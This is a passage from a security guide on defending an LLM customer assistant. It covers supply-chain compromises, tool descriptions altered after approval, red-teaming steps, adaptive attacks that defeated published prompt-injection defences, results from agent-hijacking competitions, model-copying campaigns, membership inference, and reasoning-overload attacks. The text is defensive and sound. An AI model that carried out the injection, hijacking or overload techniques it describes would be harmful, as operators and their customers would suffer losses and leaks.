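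A week later, attackers reached engineers through an extension for Cursor, a code editor with its own marketplace for add-ons. Cursor's *Security notice* says that on 29 October, for about eleven hours, the marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension that tried to give outsiders lasting access to the user's computer. It affected at most 5,000 users. The attackers usually couldn't log in, because the malicious code contained errors and lacked administrator rights on most machines, but the extension still sent them details of the computer.

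Cursor removed the extension, replaced its own keys and rebuilt the marketplace. It warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the malicious code had installed other programs that kept running. Cursor's English notice lists version 2.1.313, while its Japanese notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312, so engineers should look for both.

### Tool servers that change after approval

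A tool server is a program, often on another company's computers, that offers tools to AI agents through a standard connection. The shop's courier might run one for tracking parcels. When the assistant connects, the server sends a description of each tool, which becomes part of the model's input. The courier, or someone who has broken into its server, can therefore influence the assistant by rewriting a description months after the provider approved the tool.

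The provider can save a copy of each tool's description and permissions when it approves the server. At every connection, its software should compare the current versions with the saved copy and switch off any changed tool until an engineer has read the new text. The engineer should ask what the worst use of the changed tool would be, as the team did for each tool during planning.

This check won't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description, such as one that starts storing the data it receives. The provider can reduce the damage by sending the server as little data as possible. For example, a parcel-tracking tool needs the parcel number, but not the customer's name or address.

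### What to do first

The provider already keeps a list of the system's parts. After the LiteLLM compromise, it should add the tools that build and test the system, because Trivy was never part of the product that customers installed. It should also list the coding agents, extensions and plugins on engineers' computers. Even a complete list helps the team find a bad part only after someone else has identified it.

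| Measure | What it would have done in 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of components | Shown quickly who had the false LiteLLM | Anything nobody has reported yet |
| Lock file with hashes | Kept the false LiteLLM out of routine rebuilds | A bad version that somebody locks in by mistake |
| Waiting period | Avoided LiteLLM and the Cursor extension, if it covered both | Malicious code that stays hidden for longer |
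| Signatures | Shown that LiteLLM's release was false, if the company had signed its packages and users had checked | Faults from before the signing, and stolen signing keys |
| Isolated machine | Left malicious code with few secrets to steal | Backdoors in a model's parameters |
| Review of changed tools and instruction files | Given an engineer the chance to spot the file in Downloads | Changes behind an unchanged description |

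A firm of twenty people probably can't introduce all of these at once. It could set up lock files and a waiting period within a few days, and they protect every engineer without anyone having to remember them. Removing passwords from the build computer should come next, because that limits the damage from any malicious package. Signing every revision of the training data can wait if the firm only rents its model, but it should be in place before the firm first trains a model on what customers write.

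## Testing before release: attackers who adapt to the defence

The provider needs a team to attack the finished assistant before customers can use it, because checking the model file and the software packages doesn't show how the assistant will behave under attack.

### The steps of a red-teaming exercise

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* sets out 15 steps for such an exercise. For the latest edition, version 1.10 of 31 March 2025, the institute tried the method on an LLM system with a document store, much like the shop's assistant. The table groups the steps and applies them to the shop.

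| Part of the exercise | Steps | What the shop's provider might do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, team and schedule | 1–3 | Cover the whole assistant, appoint a lead tester who didn't build it, and reserve two weeks for testing and two for repairs |
| Environment and emergency contacts | 4–5 | Build a copy of the assistant, and agree who can stop the exercise |
| Scenarios | 6–7 | Choose the worst outcomes, then work out who could cause them and from where |
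| Attack | 8 | Try known attacks on the model, then attack the whole assistant |
| Records and clean-up | 9–10 | Save inputs and outputs, close test accounts, and restore any defence the team relaxed |
| Analysis and report | 11–13 | Estimate the damage to customers and the shop |
| Repair | 14 | Fix the most urgent weaknesses first |
| Retest | 15 | Repeat the attacks that worked |

The institute wants testers to cover the whole system, because an assistant can be insecure even if the model's supplier tested the model well. The provider rents its model, so its testers can examine the model only from outside and must respect the supplier's limits on use. But the provider can and should tell them everything about the rest of the assistant, including the system prompt, filters and access rights. Otherwise they may spend most of their two weeks learning what a patient attacker would eventually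 find out.

Testing the live assistant is the most realistic option, but it could disrupt the service or send real money to the wrong person. A copy is safer, though it may behave differently if its settings or documents are out of date. The shop's copy needs invented customers and a refund tool that records payments without making them.

The lead tester should be independent of the manager responsible for the product. In a firm of twenty, the tester could be an engineer from another project or an outside specialist who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The institute also recommends including people who know the business. The shop's returns clerk, for example, may know more about how customers cheat than a security consultant does.

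The first exercise should take place before release, with enough time left to fix problems. The institute advises the red team to begin its risk analysis during planning, when changes are easy to make, and to test again after release when the system changes, for instance through a new system prompt or further training.

A risk scenario describes something that could go wrong, such as a refund for an order that nobody returned. An attack scenario adds who would cause it and from where, such as a sender whose note appears on the courier's tracking page. In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) added items on AI agents to its companion guide on evaluation. These items may help the team think of scenarios for the refund tool.

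Automated tools can run known attacks quickly, but they report many false successes, so a person has to check the results. Before the attacks begin, the team must define what counts as a successful attack and decide how many times to repeat each one, since an input that fails once may work the next time.

With good records, the team can repeat a successful attack after the repair. The report should also cover whether the staff watching the system noticed the attack. If a hostile note triggers a refund, the provider could remove the refund tool that afternoon and spend the following week moving the refund rules into ordinary software. The retest should include variations on the original attack, because a new filter may block one wording and miss another. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that real attackers may succeed even if every test attack fails, because testers have limited time and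 resources.

### Why a list of known attacks overstates safety

A developer can collect a thousand published attacks, run them against each new version of a system and report the share that succeed. This takes little effort and shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But an attacker can try every attack on the list and then reuse only the ones that work. If ten work reliably and the rest fail, the developer will report a success rate of 1%, even though an attacker who has found those ten can succeed almost every time.

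The test also becomes easier to pass over time without the system becoming much safer. Developers train models on published attacks and adjust filters to catch them, so a model may resist the attacks on the list but not new ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, published in June 2026, tested the two models with automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful aims. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked. Most successful jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, which changed in response to the model's answers.

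### Evasion and the defences that failed

Researchers had already learned this from evasion attacks on predictive models. Let *f* be a model that gives each input *x* a label *f*(*x*), and let *y* be the correct label. Suppose the model gets this input right, so *f*(*x*) = *y*. An evasion attack finds another input *x*′ for which

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* and *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*.

Here *d* measures how much the input has changed, and *ε* is the largest change that counts as small. In a targeted attack, the model must also give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. For images, *d* is often the largest change to any one colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 8, a person may not notice the difference. In a well-known example, a model mistook a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon.

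The model is robust at *x* if no such *x*′ exists, and showing this is much harder than showing that one attack failed. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If each can move up or down by as much as 8, it has up to 17 possible values, which gives about 10<sup>185,000</sup> possible images. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so an attack can miss an *x*′ that exists. The share of test images on which an attack fails is therefore an upper limit on the share on which the model is robust.

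Tests of the shop's fraud model should cover any change a fraudster could make and still profit from the order, not only small changes. A fraudster can rewrite the delivery note, order at another time or buy different goods, but usually can't change the history of a stolen card. The testers should list the possible changes and check whether any of them leads the model to approve the order, since the shop would then lose the goods. The shop can limit the loss by hiding the fraud score, keeping the model's parameters secret, restricting repeated orders and having staff review expensive ones.

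*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers repeatedly overestimated their defences against evasion. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered inputs. The next year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences merely hid the gradients, which describe how changing an input affects the output. Standard attacks failed because they need gradients, but inputs that fooled the model still existed. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences in 2020.

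One form of adversarial training has held up better. At each step of training, the developer searches for changes to the input that fool the current version of the model and trains it to resist them. But this protects only against the kinds of change used in training. A model that has learned to ignore small changes in colour may still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

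Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack method, adapted it and gave it plenty of computing power.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
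|---|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

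Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against it, but an adaptive attack on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time. Attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test every defence in the same way. They also don't predict what would happen to the shop. In the tests of filters, for example, the attacking program received the filter's confidence score, which a stranger writing on the tracking page would never see. The researchers tested whether a determined attacker could beat each defence, and didn't measure how many real attackers would make the effort. They still consider filters useful for stopping less skilled attackers.

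Keeping the MELON defence secret made only a modest difference. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A developer who tests only with attackers who don't know about the defence may therefore detect most of the weakness, but will still underestimate it.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition against some of the defences, and they found weaknesses that an automated search missed. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the participants because one success by anyone counted for the whole group, but real attackers can also share what works.

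None of the twelve defences was designed like CaMeL, which restricts what a misled model can do. The results are therefore a reason to limit the assistant's powers before relying on filters or special training.

### CAISI's agent-hijacking tests

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, also compares old and new attacks, using agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. In each test, the agent had an ordinary task, such as handling e-mail, and came across text containing instructions to do something harmful.

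The strongest attack already available in AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded in 81%. The team developed the attacks on one group of tasks and measured them on another, so the higher rate didn't come from fitting an attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for.

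CAISI also looked separately at five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between tasks. The average is a poor basis for a decision because the tasks range from doing the user no harm to potentially destroying years of work. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

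The model is long out of date, so neither 81% nor 80% is a good estimate for a current agent, but the method is still useful. A developer can begin with the standard attacks, give skilled testers time to improve on them, and report both results.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a red-teaming competition that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of target behaviour.

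| Type of failure | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The shop's assistant is exposed to indirect attacks because it reads the tracking page. If the provider tests only the chat window, it will probably miss this easier route.

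The organisers calculated the overall rate per session and got 12.7%. This is higher than 62,000 out of 1.8 million, or about 3.4%, because a participant could make several attempts in one session.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours after one attempt, and most failed on nearly all of them after ten. These rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked.

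A later competition was harder for the attackers, who also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly what they had to make the agent do. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

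Even at a rate of 0.5%, participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successes increased roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that the large differences in models' resistance to attack can help companies choose one. The provider could benefit from comparing models' resistance directly, because Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to it.

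### Figures for models released in 2026

Newer models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card*, published on 24 July 2026. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

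According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the Gray Swan test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced a benchmark based on the 2025 competition, because Claude models had become so good at the old one that their scores barely differed. The new test is harder, but it is still a collection of known attacks, so the 2.0% is weaker evidence of how Opus 5 would hold up against people who study it and look for its particular weaknesses.

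Results for Opus 4.8 suggest that attacks could succeed much more often when the attacker adapts to the defence. Single attempts from the Gray Swan collection succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was working as a coding agent, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. The scenarios were different, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

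The setting made an even larger difference for Opus 4.6, released in February. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A shop whose assistant reads web pages can therefore infer little about its own risk from a good result for a coding agent.

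OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI described the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The provider would still need separate figures for indirect prompt injection.

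### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The table compares this formula with published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

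| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates every result because it treats all tasks as equally difficult. Suppose CAISI's five tasks had success rates of 95%, 85%, 65%, 40% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at the first four tasks but not the fifth. The average would then be 80%, which is what CAISI measured. These five rates are invented, but any mixture of easy and hard tasks has a similar effect. Extra attempts add little on easy tasks, where the attacker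 would have succeeded anyway, or on tasks that are nearly impossible.

A developer should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating the later figures from the first. The formula can also underestimate the later figures, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures.

### What a clean result proves

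Suppose the provider's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* failures and no successes is 3 divided by *n*.

That may not be low enough. The shop in the earlier worked example expected 200 injection attempts a year. At a success rate of 1%, it would have an 87% chance of at least one successful attack during the year. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the shop would still have an 18% chance of at least one successful attack.

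The bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. An attack that fails once will often keep failing, so testers who try ten different attacks 30 times each may learn little more from the 300 attempts than they would from ten. Ten failures give an upper bound of about 26%. By the same reasoning, the result for Opus 5 in the browser is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and it doesn't rule out a higher rate in unfamiliar ones.

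OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI says the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Deciding whether to release

The provider should write down its release criteria before testing begins, because a team with a launch date next week will find reasons to excuse a bad result. These might suit the shop's assistant:

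| What to measure | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|
| Another customer's data in an answer or outgoing request | One success |
| A refund above the limit, or without the required approval | One success |
| A false refund within the limit | A 95% upper bound above 2% |
| Ordinary requests that the assistant completes | A fall of more than five percentage points after adding the defences |
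| Records of successful attacks | Staff can't work out what happened from the logs |

One success is enough in the first two rows because ordinary software should make those outcomes impossible. If a tester sees another customer's address, the access control is faulty, and the team should fix it however rare the failure is.

Preventing small false refunds depends partly on how well the model resists hostile text, so the provider has to accept some risk. With 200 attempts a year and a $500 limit on each loss, a 2% success rate would cost up to $2,000 a year. If the shop can accept that, the testers need about 150 attempts without a success to meet the criterion. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 240 in total. They must choose the number in advance so that they can't keep testing until the result looks good enough.

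The team should test the model alone, and then with each safeguard switched on. Anthropic found that attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A developer who had tested only the complete system with the old safeguards might not have noticed how little they contributed.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the release. OpenAI, for example, introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of models such as GPT-6 Astra. At the shop's provider, the decision should belong to a named manager who has read the test report and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

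### Adding new attacks to the test set

When the lead engineer marks an attack in the provider's log of reported attacks as relevant, a tester should add a test case that records what the attacker controls, what would count as success and when the attack became public. The team can then see how old its newest test is. If nobody has added one for a year, a clean result is very weak evidence that the system can withstand current attacks.

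A small team should give priority to attacks that have beaten a strong model, because these tend to work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models in their comparison. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, the weakest open-weight model there, worked on Opus 4.5.

The testers should hide some cases from the engineers who build the defences, and use those only for the final test. Otherwise the engineers may fix the individual cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers should keep old attacks in the automated set, because a new model may be vulnerable to something its predecessor resisted. They should report the results for old and new attacks separately, because a hundred easy passes on old attacks could hide several failures on new ones.

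The provider should run the automated test set after every change to the model, system prompt, tools or filters. Skilled people should attack the system again before each major release. Dziemian and colleagues hope to provide fresh test material through quarterly competitions. The provider must protect the test set and the reports, since an attacker with both could learn which methods worked and which weaknesses remain unrepaired.

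## Operation: model copying, data leakage and overload

A red team usually looks for a single message that makes the assistant misbehave. Once the assistant is open to the public, an attacker can also do harm with thousands of messages that each look harmless. The attacker can use them to copy the model, find out whose data went into it, or run up a bill that the operator can't pay. Staff are unlikely to notice these attacks by reading individual conversations, so they have to look for patterns across the logs.

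### What answers reveal about a model

Suppose a rival wants to copy the shop's fraud model. If the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", each answer carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits, so the rival could in principle learn as much from 1,500 scores as from 10,000 decisions. Hiding the score also makes evasion harder, and the checkout page needs only the decision.

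For LLMs, the AI Security Subcommittee advises providers to withhold the probability of each word if nobody needs it, and to limit the rate of requests. But a copier can train a model on the text alone. In distillation, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model on them. The most useful text is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because the student can learn how to work through a problem. A copier can also have the teacher grade the student's work, and hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent that.

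### The copying that Anthropic reported in February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
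| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately within weeks. They were more suspicious as a group. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. More generally, Anthropic saw variations of one request arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

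Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for export controls that would hold back its competitors. However, Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google said in February that they too had been victims, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries.

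In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
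| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume three full months. The five totals add up to more than eleven times the February figure, but Anthropic did not say what period that figure covers and has since improved its detection, so copying could have grown by much less.

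Some of the traffic also came from ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for any reasonable limit on individual accounts to catch. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and those people may not have known that anyone was copying the model.

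Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them all at once. It also summarises Claude's reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training, and requires some suspicious users to prove their identity. These measures have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. Zhipu gave up on the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

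### Where legitimate training ends

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusations to six companies, including the three from February, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), but China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that US companies use too, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

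Both sides accept that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic calls it illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. Permission is the most useful of these tests, and Kiribuchi and colleagues also treat it as the dividing line. A company could buy ten million answers under a contract that lets it train on them and do nothing wrong. Obtaining even a thousand through false accounts could break the rules.

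Critics can fairly ask whether American companies meet the same standard. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. In July, Beijing accused US companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). This weakens Anthropic's moral position but does not affect whether the 24,000 accounts were fraudulent.

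It is less certain how much the copying helped. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but some of their details don't match other evidence. They say DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In Anthropic's September report, the requests that Moonshot relayed went mostly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable described is Zhipu's. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had reported researchers' complaints that the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence.

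Smaller companies should still prepare for copying. Google Cloud expects these attacks to spread beyond the largest laboratories and advises anyone who offers a model as a service to watch for them. The shop's provider should also state in its contracts whether customers may train models on the assistant's answers, so that honest customers know the rule.

### Finding out whose data went into a model

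In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The answer may be harmless if the model belongs to a garden shop, but could reveal an illness if it belongs to a clinic. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's output to reconstruct information about its training data, such as an approximate face from a face recognition system. LLM providers should worry most about answers that repeat an old conversation word for word.

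The strongest membership tests require the attacker to train many other models for comparison, some with the record in question and some without. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tried such a test on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

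Weaker tests need less computing power, but Hayes and Shumailov describe them as brittle, with success close to arbitrary. If a weaker test finds no leakage, the reason may simply be that the test is poor. Hayes and Shumailov also found no simple relationship between success at membership inference and other measures of privacy.

An average can hide serious leaks too. Suppose a test identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which looks almost perfectly safe. But if the training data covered 100,000 customers, an attacker could identify 1,000 of them. Developers should therefore also report how many records a test identifies with very few false alarms.

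*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that large models are harder targets for membership inference because developers train them on more text and pass over it fewer times, so each record leaves a weaker trace. This is little reassurance for a provider that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer conversations and passes over them several times.

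Membership tests may leave little in the logs except odd requests that contain a person's details. The provider can limit the harm more effectively before training, by removing names and duplicate records. It can also add records of a few invented customers to the training data and set an alert for their addresses. If one of these addresses appears in an answer, the model is repeating its training data.

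### Overload and the operator's bill

Some inputs take far more computing than others. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which specially chosen inputs increased the energy use and delay of translation services by a factor of up to 6,000. With LLMs, the amount of computing depends heavily on the length of the output, including any reasoning hidden from the user. Models that reason at length can waste computing even without an attacker. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), they may write long, repetitive reasoning for a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

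An attacker may need only the chat window. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) lengthened models' reasoning by three to nine times without making their answers worse. In *OverThink* (2025), text on an outside page made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still answer correctly. The shop's customers would see a normal reply, perhaps after a longer wait, so the shop might not notice the attack until its monthly bill arrives.

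Suppose each request to the assistant costs the provider $0.02. An attacker who sends 50 requests a second costs the provider $3,600 an hour. If the provider limits each account to one request a second and the attacker has 20 accounts, the cost falls to $1,440 an hour, which is still far too much. With 100 accounts, the attacker could cost the provider $7,200 an hour.

A limit of one request a second is also much higher than a shopper needs. If each account were limited to 60 requests an hour, the 20 accounts would cost the provider only $24 an hour. But if reasoning made up half the normal cost and rose 46-fold, each request would cost $0.47, for a total of $564 an hour. The provider therefore needs to limit the cost of each request too, which it can do by stopping a reply after a set number of tokens or tool calls. With a limit of five cents per request, the same accounts would cost at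 most $60 an hour.

An attacker with thousands of accounts could still run up a large bill, so the provider also needs a limit on total spending. If reaching that limit switched the assistant off, the attacker could make it unavailable to everyone. When spending gets close to the limit, the provider could instead slow down new accounts first and send other customers to an ordinary order-tracking page.

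An attacker with a stolen AI access key can also spend a company's money without going through its assistant. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. The provider should give each key its own spending limit and check where requests come from, because limits on the chat window don't restrict requests made with a stolen key.

### What to log and when to raise an alert

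For each request, the provider should record the time, account, access key, network address, model version, cost, tools used and outside pages read. It should count input, reasoning and output tokens separately, because a single total can hide a jump in reasoning tokens. It also needs a way to see whether two accounts share payment details.

The first two alerts below come from the US agencies' advice, and the next two from what Anthropic saw in February.

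| Change | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new account immediately uses all it is allowed | Copying or overload | A company has moved from another supplier |
| A subscription's usage far exceeds what one person needs | Several people copying through one account | An enthusiastic customer |
| Many accounts share payment details, timing or wording | Coordinated copying | A class or an office is using the service |
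| A group of accounts switches to a new model within a day | Copying | Developers want to try it |
| Reasoning per request rises but answers look normal | Overload through outside text | The supplier has updated the model |
| An answer contains an address unrelated to the customer | Data leakage | The customer typed it in |
| A key's spending rises, or its requests come from a new place | Theft of the key | The provider has added a server |

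Each alert should compare a request with others of the same type. A refund dispute may take five times as much reasoning as a question about opening hours, so one threshold for both would miss some attacks and produce many false alarms. The provider could record a normal range for each type of request over several quiet weeks and update it after the model changes.

### The cost to honest users

Even a good detector flags many innocent users when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of a service's 100,000 accounts are copying the model. A detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag nine copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. More than 99% of the flagged accounts will be innocent, so the provider shouldn't ban them automatically. It could ask for more identification or look for a second sign, such as shared payment details.

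The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers for suspected copiers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says this can mean shallower reasoning or a different style, without telling the account holder. Secrecy makes the change harder for copiers to work around, but in the example, 1,000 honest customers would also get worse answers and not know to complain. A large laboratory facing millions of copied exchanges may think that worthwhile. For a shop assistant, it is better to slow the account down and tell the customer why.

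Logs are themselves a privacy risk. The AI Security Subcommittee notes that a system's purpose and terms of service may affect whether a provider can keep audit logs and who may read them. Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can learn from its users' text. Some of the exchanges it describes came from people who thought they were using a Chinese model, and included passwords, surveillance data and internal company documents.

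The provider can reduce this risk by storing conversation text separately from the counts and costs. It might delete the text after 30 days but keep the counts for a year. It can replace each card number with a code that stays the same across accounts, so it can still see that 50 accounts share a card. Only a few named employees should be able to read the text, and the system should record each time they do.

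### Searching old logs for a new attack

By the time the lead engineer reads about a new attack, someone may already have used it against the assistant. The engineer should therefore check the logs for signs of it. After reading *OverThink*, for example, the engineer could look for requests in which the assistant read an outside page and used far more reasoning than usual, even if the answer was correct.

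It is safer to search for a rise in running costs than for the wording in the report, because attackers can change the wording, but an overload attack that doesn't raise costs has failed. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a November paper on overload, points out that some earlier attacks relied on handwritten templates and worked only on particular models.

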